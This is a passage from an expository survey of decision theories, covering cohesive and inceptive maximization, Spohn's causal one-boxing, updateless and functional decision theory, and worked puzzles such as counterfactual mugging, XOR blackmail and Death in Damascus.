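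On the evidential version of this theory, the traveller who was unconscious when the driver found him should pay even though he promised nothing, because a strategy of paying in such cases is worth far more than a strategy of keeping the money. Eve has no best strategy, but the theory permits her to stop at some point. Meacham notes that a resolute chooser who had planned to stop would be obliged to do so.

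The agent's ranking of strategies never changes, but she still uses what she learns, because her strategy can prescribe different acts for different discoveries. A theory is updateless if it judges policies by the probabilities held before the present observation, and Wei Dai had proposed his own updateless theory the year before. It may seem odd to act on credences one no longer has. Meacham answers that anyone who insists on maximizing expected utility by current credences is assuming the standard theory, and that people should instead compare the theories by how plausible their advice is.

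Some of cohesive decision theory's advice is not very plausible. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink. Standard decision theory would recommend staying home. Cohesive decision theory's formula measures how good it would be to stick to a strategy, regardless of whether she will. A supporter could restrict the comparison to strategies she is capable of following, but the theory would then need an account of what people are capable of.

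The theory also depends on what "initial credences" are. They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but Meacham thinks it arbitrary to give those that authority. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Another possibility is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

### Not knowing the date

Someone with no evidence whatsoever does not know what day it is. Greene argues that, on the ur-prior reading, this can lead the traveller to keep his money. Suppose the driver is nearly infallible and makes her prediction on 1 July 2013. If it is still June, the traveller would do well to bind himself to paying. If it is already August and he is home, he would only lose $1,000 by it. The best strategy therefore depends on the ur-prior probability, a, that he is located before the prediction. Paying is better when

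999,000a > 1,000(1 − a)

which simplifies to a > 0.001. Suppose he gives equal probability to each of 30,000 possible days. If the prediction falls on the hundredth of them, a is 0.0033 and he should pay. If it falls on the twentieth, a is about 0.0006 and he should keep the money. With a reward of $500,000 instead of $1,000, he should pay only if a is over one half. Greene objects that these distinctions are arbitrary, and that travellers who keep the money because of them will be left in the desert like anyone else who keeps it.

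Greene's objection fails against the evidential version of Meacham's formula. The calculation assumes that a strategy takes effect on some unknown date and is worth only what it would cause from then on, but the evidential version does not assume this. Supposing that the traveller follows a paying strategy is good evidence that the driver predicts payment, whether or not the prediction has already been made, as long as the traveller sets aside the fact that he was rescued. Someone reasoning from ur-priors sets aside all his evidence, including the rescue. For him the paying strategy is worth nearly $999,000 and the non-paying strategy nearly nothing, whatever the value of a.

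The objection has more force against the causal version, which depends on whether following the strategy would cause a favourable prediction. A strategy that has shaped the traveller's character since childhood could cause one, but a strategy he adopts today may come too late. The formula does not specify which of these to suppose. Greene thinks that expected utility should be causal, so for him this is a real gap. He allows that cohesive decision theory might avoid the problem if the initial credences are those of an ideal person who knows where she is in time.

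### Inceptive maximization

Greene supplies the missing date. According to his theory, inceptive maximization, an agent should perform an act if it belongs to the plan that would have maximized expected utility "at the beginning". She need not have made the plan, and the plan can depend on what she later learns. The traveller should pay if the driver was at all good at predicting him. If he learns that the driver was guessing, he may keep his money, because a plan to pay would have gained him nothing.

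Because the theory uses causal expected utility, it treats the smoking lesion differently from Newcomb's problem. In Greene's version, chance alone determines who develops the lesion, and 90% of those who have it smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. A plan not to smoke would not prevent the lesion, even if the agent made it before the lesion formed, so an inceptive maximizer who enjoys smoking will smoke. In Newcomb's problem, a plan to leave the thousand, made before the forecast, would make the million more likely. Nozick had challenged people to explain why dominance reasoning is so clearly right in medical cases and so doubtful in Newcomb's problem. Greene's answer is that only the Predictor responds to what the agent is going to do. His theory also recommends one-boxing whether or not the second box is open, whereas EDT recommends it only when the box is closed.

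If "the beginning" means the beginning of the agent's life, she should take one box if the Predictor made its forecast a minute after her birth, and both boxes if it did so a minute before. Greene finds this arbitrary and leans towards the beginning of everything. The agent is then asking what it would have been best to commit to at a time when nobody could have committed to anything, so "commitment" has little of its ordinary meaning here. A promise or a resolution is something the agent did, and that might give her a reason to act on it. Without such an act, Greene has to rely entirely on the claim that people who choose this way can expect to do better.

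### The nested Newcomb problem

Greene rejects retrograde maximization, the view that an agent need not go back so far and should do whatever she would have planned to do at some earlier time. The counterexample involves two predictions. One psychologist gave the agent $1,000,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would accept a later offer of $1,000. A second psychologist then put $1,000,000 in the agent's bank account if he predicted that the agent would refuse the offer. He now offers her the $1,000. Each psychologist is right 90% of the time.

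Before either prediction, both rewards still depend on the agent's plan:

accept: 0.9 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 900,101,000

refuse: 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 100,900,000

Between the two predictions, she either has the billion or does not, and her plan can affect only the million:

accept: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

refuse: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

After both predictions, only the thousand is left to decide. The table omits whatever she can no longer affect.

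| When she evaluates the plan | Accept the $1,000 | Refuse it | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both predictions | $900,101,000 | $100,900,000 | Accept |
| Between the predictions | $101,000 | $900,000 | Refuse |
| After both predictions | $1,000 | $0 | Accept |

Accepting was the best plan at one earlier time and refusing was the best plan at another, so retrograde maximization requires her to do both. Inceptive maximization requires her to accept. People who refuse tend to end up about $800 million poorer, and Greene thinks refusing is plainly irrational. Yet a resolute chooser who first heard of the arrangement after the first prediction and before the second would resolve to refuse, and would keep to it.

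Suppose a third psychologist with the same record had set aside a trillion dollars for the agent before she was born, if he predicted that she would refuse. Accepting would still be the best plan as of her birth, but refusing would be the best plan as of the beginning of time. "What I would have committed to" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify the time of the commitment. An agent who wants to profit from every prediction has to choose a time before all of them.

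Justin Fisher's theory raises the same question. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, he repaired Gauthier's proposal that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. Fisher assesses dispositions as of a "critical point", and if that point falls within the agent's life, it comes too late for a prediction made before her birth. A defender can move the point back and say that the world already had dispositions that would lead to hers. This gives the right result in Newcomb's problem, though it is hard to see how those earlier dispositions are the agent's. Fisher argues that his theory serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality better than CDT does. He does not think that intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer either theory.

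### Committed all along

Wolfgang Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but he came to see the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrationality as self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argued that causalists should take one box, and that they can do so without judging the act from an earlier time.

The usual causal picture of the problem contains the act, the prediction and the money. Spohn adds the decision, by which he means the whole state of mind that produces the act, including the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. The act cannot cause the earlier prediction, but a decision that was in place before the prediction can cause both. In that case, deciding to take one box helps to bring about the million, so it is the better decision on ordinary causal grounds. The agent carries it out when she reaches the boxes.

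The toxin puzzle fits this picture well, since the billionaire asks for a decision before midnight. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. If a person decides tonight in that sense, her decision causes the scanner to detect her intention and causes her to drink the toxin tomorrow. Deciding to drink is worthwhile because a million dollars is worth a day's illness.

He still allows the agent to smoke in the usual smoking lesion story. In his variant, the desire to smoke itself, rather than a gene behind it, causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case the agent should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He accepts evidence from acts only in this structure, where the agent's own decision is the common cause, so he regards himself as a causalist and not an evidentialist.

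In the standard Newcomb story, the agent begins to deliberate after the forecast. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that the Predictor had observed her rationality. When she deliberates, she only discovers this commitment. He says that people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that they often find on reflection that their minds were already made up. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

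Spohn's account is weak because a causalist who has taken two boxes all her life was not already committed to taking one. Spohn can say that she would have been if she were fully rational, but they disagree about whether rationality requires that commitment. His account also fails when the prediction was made before the agent was born, since even a lifelong commitment would come too late to cause it.

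Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending "pre-emptive binding", in which people turn themselves into agents who blindly take one box, even if they have no reason to expect a Newcomb problem. He sees the theories of Meacham and Fisher, and the later functional decision theory, as generalizations of this idea in which the agent chooses deliberately but asks what successful agents are disposed to do. He objects that nobody knows in advance which dispositions will succeed. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the closed box only if she detects that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, but those who would one-box in the original get $1,000, while those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

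If the forecasts are always right, a commitment to one-boxing gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it is worth making only if the original problem is more than about 1.001 times as likely as the Revenge. One of Schwarz's readers replied that the original is much more likely, because people constantly reward those they judge to be trustworthy and hardly ever penalize them for it. Schwarz doubted that everyday cases of trust show this. Real people also care about integrity, morality and their reputations, which may give them enough reason to keep their word without any special theory of choice.

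## Updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2010

Greene dated the agent's hypothetical commitment to the beginning of everything so that it would come before any prediction. Updateless decision theory gives similar advice, but the advice doesn't depend on when she might have committed herself. The theory came out of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where members had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" that Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published. In August 2009 Wei Dai, who saw little hope that Yudkowsky's theory would be published soon, combined the forum's ideas with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

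### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example was a problem Vladimir Nesov had posted that March in *Counterfactual Mugging*. The Predictor tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, provided it had predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the Predictor now asks for the $100. She knows that it is honest and that she will never meet it again, and she had not heard of the game until now.

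If the Predictor never errs, her two policies have these values before the toss:

pay on tails: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

refuse on tails: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0.

An agent updates by replacing her earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. If she updates on tails, she gives heads a probability of zero, and heads was the only case in which being disposed to pay benefited her. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causalists and evidentialists both refuse to pay. For the same reasons, they would also refuse to pay the driver's reward once they were home from the desert.

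This case is harder than the traveller's, though. He has been rescued by the time he pays the driver, whereas the agent who pays on tails has received nothing and never will. Nesov made it harder still by supposing that the coin was deterministic, so that heads was never going to happen. The agent therefore cannot justify paying by saying that it benefits another self in some other branch of reality.

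The Predictor does not have to be infallible. If it is right with probability p about payers and refusers alike, a policy of paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p). Paying is better when p > 0.505.

### The updateless calculation

Dai asked what program an AI should run if it can read its own source code. The AI's memories and sensory data are the program's input, and its decision is the output. Any other program that runs the same code on the same input gets the same output. If the Predictor works by running a model of the agent, her choice of output determines both what she does and what the Predictor expects, although neither causes the other. Dai therefore treated the whole world as a program in which the agent's code may appear in several places.

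In the form the theory took in 2010, the agent goes through four steps:

1. She takes her prior, the probabilities she gives to the ways the world might be before she takes account of her present observation.
2. She lists the policies open to her.
3. For each policy, she works out what would happen in each possible world if her program implemented it, including what any Predictor or copy of her would do. She averages the values of the results, weighted by the prior.
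4. She picks the policy with the highest average, finds the act it assigns to what she has actually observed, and performs it.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If her policy is to pay on tails, she ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If her policy is to refuse, she ends with $100 either way. Paying on tails is therefore the best policy. The agent uses her observation only at the last step, to find which action this policy prescribes, so she pays when she sees tails.

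Despite the name, an updateless agent can still learn from evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must give a probability that the ball will be red. She gets the highest expected score by matching the true proportions. If the first ball is red, an ordinary Bayesian updates and gives 4/9 for the second. The updateless agent also gives 4/9, because what her policy prescribes after one red ball affects her score only in the sequences that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too.

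In the urn case, what an agent does after seeing red doesn't affect the cases in which she sees white, so she can ignore them. In counterfactual mugging, what she would do on tails determines what she gets on heads, and an agent who updates on seeing tails leaves that effect out of her calculation.

One may still object that she is giving up real money for a world that does not exist. Forum members later devised a symmetrical version in which the payer always comes out ahead. Whichever way the coin lands, the Predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 on either result, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. An updating agent can answer that keeping her $100 now leaves her $100 richer, whatever she would have done had the coin landed the other way. That is true of each act,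 but agents who reason this way on both results know in advance that they will forgo $9,900.

Another objection from the forum imagines a second being, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability r and otherwise play Nesov's game. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − r) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000r, so she should refuse if r is more than about 0.33. One reply was that once the Predictor has appeared and asked for money, the chance of No-mega is negligible. An updateless agent cannot use that reply, because she judges her policy by the probabilities she had before the Predictor appeared. She can only say that No-mega was always much less likely than the Predictor. Whether she pays therefore depends on her prior, and the theory does not specify what that prior should be.

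### Two numbered copies

Dai's original version compared possible outputs only for the observation the agent had actually made, rather than comparing whole policies, though it still used the prior to evaluate them. This makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has only one choice to make. Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best policy, until he found "an apparent counter-example to this assumption", as he says in a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, a 2024 retrospective.

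In the example, which he posted in February 2010, the Predictor tells the agent that it has copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Suppose she is copy 1 and follows the original theory. She needs to know what her choosing A implies about copy 2, who runs the same program on a different input. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry her choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and she expects nothing from either choice. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry her choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and she expects $10 from either choice. She is indifferent in both cases, so she may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, and then they get nothing.

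Dai's correction, known as UDT 1.1, has each copy set her number aside until she has compared the complete policies.

| If numbered 1 | If numbered 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. Since both copies run the same program and neither has yet used her number, they break the tie the same way. If they settle on the third row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. If each copy had tossed a coin instead, her expected payoff would have been $5, because the two would choose the same letter half the time.

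McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, stated the corrected rule as a formula. The expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum is over every possible history E of the worlds the agent cares about. U(E) is the value of that history, and M(f, E) is its probability if her program implements f. The agent finds the f with the highest EU and then applies it to her input.

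Some readers thought that the original theory could already solve the problem. The inputs "1" and "2" are different, so the agent need not treat them symmetrically, and if she happened to believe that copy 2 would choose B whichever option she chose, she would choose A. Others replied that this belief had been picked because it gives the right answer. The correction is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the agent happening to hold the right belief. However, it does require the copies to have the same program and the same preferences. Two agents with different programs might break the tie differently, and Dai doubted that logical connections between agents would be enough to produce fair cooperation among them.

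The 2010 version therefore departs from ordinary decision theory in two ways. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent who wants to act as she would ideally have precommitted to act must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and must stop updating on her observations. Dai's two examples show why she must do both. If she chooses a rule but first updates on tails, the rule of paying looks like a loss of $100. If she doesn't update but chooses single acts, she may fail to coordinate with her copy.

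### A digit of pi

In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. The Predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the Predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided she would have paid on learning that it was even. Before anyone computes the digit, she can reasonably think it equally likely to be odd or even, so paying again has an expected gain of $4,950. But the digit could never have been odd, whereas a coin could in some sense have landed the other way.

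Nesov thought that this difference should not matter. In both cases the agent starts out ignorant, and the Predictor considers what she would do given each answer. He wrote that when the digit is odd, the Predictor might find the part of her program that works out whether the digit is odd, replace the result with "even", and run the altered program to see whether it pays.

The prediction then depends on how the Predictor carries out the test. Suppose it leaves her program unchanged and only tells the simulated agent that the digit is even. She could calculate the digit herself and pay only if it is odd. When the digit is odd, the simulated agent calculates this and pays, so the real agent receives $10,000. When it is even, the real agent calculates that and refuses. This policy is worth $5,000, more than paying whenever asked. It fails against Nesov's Predictor, because the altered program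 will find that the digit is "even" and refuse.

One of Nesov's readers objected that there is no objective fact about what a given program would do if an odd digit were even. The answer depends on which parts of the program the Predictor changes. The reader also asked about a game that depends on whether 1 is even. Isolating one digit of pi may be easy, but it is hard to see how one could change someone's belief about whether 1 is even and leave the rest of their arithmetic intact. Nesov accepted that this would be much harder but thought the same idea applied.

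A reply on the same page proposed a way to avoid the difficulty. An agent who knows that the Predictor alters programs cannot be sure that her program is the original when her calculation gives "even". The digit may be even, or it may be odd and she may be the altered simulation. She should therefore act as if she did not know whether the digit is even, and pay. She only has to suppose that her calculation might be wrong, not that mathematics could have been different.

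### Being updateless about logic

An agent can be updateless about her observations (empirically updateless) without being updateless about logic. To be logically updateless, she must also judge policies by the probabilities she held before her calculations. This is much harder to define because every mathematical truth has probability 1 in standard probability theory, so no prior makes the 10,000th digit of pi equally likely to be odd or even. A logically updateless agent would need a "logical prior" that gives some weight to statements that are in fact contradictory.

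She would also have to keep it. A theory is reflectively consistent if its followers would never want to change or bind how they will choose later. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, argues that an AI that bets on digits of pi much as it bets on coins seems to need a fixed logical prior to be reflectively consistent. The AI would then keep paying in the mathematical version of the game even when the answer was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Many people who would pay after an unlucky coin toss will find that absurd.

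In 2013, participants at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, tried to construct such priors. One attempt in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* gives every complete mathematical theory, consistent or not, a "quality" equal to the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. Only fully consistent theories score 1. A statement gets the quality of the highest-quality theory that contains it. The problem with this attempt was that the Predictor needs to know what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different, which a ranking of theories does not determine.

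Even with an ordinary coin, the third step of the theory requires an agent to suppose something impossible. If she is a deterministic program, she will implement one particular policy, and it is mathematically false that she implements any other. Dai assumed that she has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that works out what would follow if she did, and he listed how it works as an open problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) gives an example of how such reasoning can go badly wrong. A program can take $5 or $10, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

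Let L be the statement "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." If there is a proof of L, the program will find it and take the $5. The first half of L is then true, and so is the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. The program can therefore prove that if L is provable, L is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. So L is provable, and given enough time the program finds a proof and takes the $5.

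Nobody would accept this as a good reason to leave $10 on the table, but it contains no logical error. The theory needs another account of "if I did this" that gives sensible answers about acts the agent could prove she will not perform. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem, along with how to combine Dai's theory with uncertainty about logic. An agent also needs some mathematics to work out which policy is best, so she cannot set all of it aside. A full theory would have to specify which calculations she may rely on and which she must treat as if she had not done them.

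### Would she have committed to it?

An agent who had known about Nesov's game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. Refusing would then cost her more than paying, so even a causalist would hand over the $100. Nesov ruled this out by having her learn of the game only after the toss. When asked whether she should have precommitted, he answered that she could generalise the idea and compute the right decision when the time comes. The updateless agent does this, so she needs neither advance warning nor a precommitment. Yudkowsky took the same view in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, also from August 2009, where he called the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best".

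Many people nevertheless explain the theory in terms of commitment. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), quotes Demski and Garrabrant's definition, on which an updateless agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". This fits the standard examples well. Before the toss, the agent would have committed to paying. Before the copying, when there was only one of her, she would have committed to choosing A if she turned out to be number 1 and B if number 2. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post similarly suggested that an AI should act on the table of responses its creator would have written, given enough time to consider every possible input.

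The description also makes the theory easier to accept. Someone who has lost the toss may see no point in paying for a reward she cannot get, but she can understand keeping an arrangement she would have welcomed a minute earlier.

As a definition, however, it depends on which earlier self one has in mind. If the Predictor had formed its model of a causalist before she was born, she would have seen no reason to commit to paying. Under Dai's theory, she should still pay, provided that the model runs the same program as she does, whenever the Predictor made it. Meacham's cohesive decision theory faces a similar choice between its causal and evidential versions. Commitment settles when the agent should evaluate her policy, but she still needs an account of what depends on that policy.

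The description works least well for the digit of pi. With a coin, she did not know the result before the toss. But she may have learned the digit as a child, before she could have thought about the game, or be able to calculate it as soon as anyone mentions it. There may never have been a time when she understood the offer but did not know the digit. Describing paying as what she would have committed to therefore requires imagining an earlier self who knew less mathematics than she ever did while considering such bargains, but enough to work out the best policy.

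Dai's calculation requires a prior, which the agent may never have held, and makes no reference to an earlier self. Once the coin has landed tails, her only reason to pay under Dai's theory is that paying is part of the best policy as judged by her prior.

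## Functional decision theory, 2010 to 2023

Dai's calculation requires no earlier self, but it does require the agent to know what would happen if her program chose differently. Yudkowsky had started from the same problem. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, published his timeless decision theory as a report in 2010. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though she were determining the output of the computation she runs, everywhere that computation occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turned this idea into a formula and defended it in terms that academic philosophers use. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, then made the case for the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

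The 2010 report made an argument about commitments that the later paper repeats. A causalist would gladly bind herself, before the forecast, to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but in the smoking lesion case she would see no point in binding herself to give up smoking, even before any cancer spreads. Gibbard and Harper had treated the two problems as parallel, so that a rational agent must either one-box and abstain or two-box and smoke. If even a causalist treats them differently when she hears of them early enough, they can't be parallel in every way that matters.

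Greene explained the difference by asking what plan would have been best at the beginning of everything. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an explanation that an agent could use at the moment of choice. Their explanation was that a Predictor, unlike a lesion, models how the agent reasons.

### Subjunctive dependence

Two calculators are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If a Predictor has an accurate model of an agent, her act and its forecast both depend in this way on what her decision procedure outputs. A faulty calculator or a rough model weakens the link but doesn't remove it.

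Two calculators' answers can be subjunctively dependent without a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but people would also expect a working calculator built by aliens on the far side of the universe to give the same sum. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else. Correlation alone isn't enough. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one for Paris.

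Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that a Predictor bases its predictions on eye colour alone. The Predictor may be right about nearly all blue-eyed people, but its forecast doesn't depend on how any of them decides, so a blue-eyed agent who follows FDT and knows this will take both boxes.

### The two formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. The expression do(X = x) means that she sets X to the value x, recalculates everything downstream of X, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Let V be the value of the outcome and E its expectation. A causalist who has observed x chooses the act a that maximizes

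CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

and a follower of FDT chooses the act a that maximizes

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure when its inputs are her probabilities P, her graph G and her observation x.

The causalist intervenes on her act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the forecast. The follower of FDT intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. Her graph has arrows from that output to both her act and the forecast, so the two change together. She holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on the output, such as whether she has a lesion.

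They also treat observations differently. The causalist conditions on what she has seen. The follower of FDT uses it only to pick out which output to vary. If she sees a million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she varies what her procedure outputs for the input "full", and she allows that with a different output she might have seen an empty box. With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, and assuming that she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, her sums are

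one box on seeing the million: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

both boxes on seeing the million: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She therefore leaves the thousand, even though she can see that the million is there.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know they reason the same way, but neither can influence the other. The table shows what the agent gets.

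| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with the twin in place of the Predictor, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. A causalist defects for the same reason she takes both boxes. Her twin also defects, and each leaves with $1,000. A follower of FDT asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should end. She gets $1,000,000 if it leads them both to cooperate and $1,000 if it leads them both to defect, so she cooperates.

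The twins don't have to be perfect copies. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses a milder dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 7 to each player and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 1. If the other player's choice matches the agent's with probability p, cooperating is better when

7p + 1(1 − p) > 4p + 10(1 − p)

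or p > 0.75. At 80%, cooperation is worth 5.8 and defection 5.2. Against a causalist, who will defect whatever the agent's procedure outputs, a follower of FDT defects as well.

Evidentialists also cooperate with their twins, because their own cooperation would be good news about what the twin is doing. Separating FDT from EDT requires a case in which such good news is no reason to act. The smoking lesion was supposed to be one, but Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon it, because evidentialists in that story don't smoke, so a population of evidentialists would show no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

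### XOR blackmail

Their replacement comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He sends a letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. (In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

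The evidentialist reasons that, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she has them:

V(pay) = −1,000

V(refuse) = −1,000,000

She pays, and the tickle defence can't help her, because she would still pay if she understood her own motives perfectly. Anyone who can predict her can keep charging her for well-timed good news.

A causalist refuses to pay, because paying makes her $1,000 poorer whether or not the termites are there. A follower of FDT also refuses, but she reaches that choice by comparing what would happen under each output of her decision procedure.

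| If she gets a letter, she would | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Let t be the probability of termites, which doesn't depend on her procedure. Then

pay: −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

refuse: −1,000,000t

and refusing is better by 1,000(1 − t). Levinstein and Soares have a slightly different sum, in which a payer loses the $1,000 whether or not she has termites, so that refusing is better by the full $1,000. With an infallible predictor, a payer who has termites never receives the letter and so never pays. The verdict is the same on both calculations. All that paying achieves is to change the circumstances in which the letter arrives.

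Suppose the causalist and the follower of FDT both have termites, and someone asks them what would have happened had they paid. The causalist says that she would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000, which means that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The follower of FDT says that no letter would have come.

### Death in Damascus

The causalist's answer does no harm in that case, but it does harm when Death is the predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Gibbard and Harper's story, the agent is in Damascus and can stay there or flee to Aleppo for $1,000. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her. Death will come for her tomorrow, and his appointment book already lists the city where he predicted she would be. She will die in either city, so a follower of FDT stays and saves the $1,000.

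A causalist again finds that whichever city she settles on, the other looks safer. On James Joyce's version of CDT, she settles at the point where the two options look equally good. If s is her probability of staying, this happens when

1,000,000(1 − s) = 1,000,000s − 1,000

or s = 0.5005. Joyce permits her to do either, so she may spend $1,000 on a journey that she knows won't save her. She also turns down an offer that Arif Ahmed devised, of a truly random coin for $1. The coin would give her an even chance of escaping Death, but in her calculation she already has one.

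Since causalists disagree about what to do in unstable cases like this one, Levinstein and Soares added a third option that every standard version of CDT rejects. The agent can climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth 500 to her because she would get to talk to the gods, and surviving is worth −1. In either city, dying is worth 0 and surviving 1,000. Either city is therefore better than Olympus wherever Death is, since she gets at least 0 instead of −1 if he is in one of the cities, and 1,000 instead of 500 if he is on Olympus. The causalist treats Death's location as fixed, so she goes to one of the cities, dies and gets 0, while the follower of FDT climbs Olympus, dies there and gets 500.

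### What a commitment would fix

Committing early enough would solve most of these problems. A causalist who could commit before Death made his forecast would commit to staying in Damascus, or to climbing Olympus if she had that option. An evidentialist who could commit before the letter came would commit to refusing. If the chance of termites is 1%, she expects to lose $10,990 if she would pay on getting the letter and $10,000 if she would refuse, so the commitment is worth up to $990 to her.

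The twin prisoner's dilemma is different. A causalist who can bind herself to cooperate before she enters the room will decline, because her twin won't respond to the commitment and she thinks it would only cost her $1,000. Committing would help if someone had made both agents by copying a single program and she could bind that program before the copying. But if the twins came to reason alike independently, as with the human and alien calculators, neither could ever have committed both. What the agent should do then depends entirely on what she should suppose about her twin when she supposes that she cooperates.

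### Acting as though committed

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of FDT needs no precommitments because she acts as she would have precommitted to act. The formula gives this result without her having to work out what she would have committed to earlier. When she compares two outputs, she lets the Predictor's forecast vary with them, even if the Predictor made it before she was born. She therefore weighs the same benefits when she chooses that a commitment would have secured.

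Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a second kind of blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays $1,000, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causalists and evidentialists pay, and would willingly have paid beforehand to commit themselves to refusing. An agent who follows FDT refuses without such a commitment, so an infallible blackmailer does not start the program.

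If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability e, refusing costs $1,000,000e on average and paying costs $1,000. The agent therefore refuses when e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, she expects to lose $900 by being a refuser, which is less than the cost of paying. She refuses even when the program is already running and she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. Parfit's threat-ignorer, who died rather than hand over a coconut, was in much the same position.

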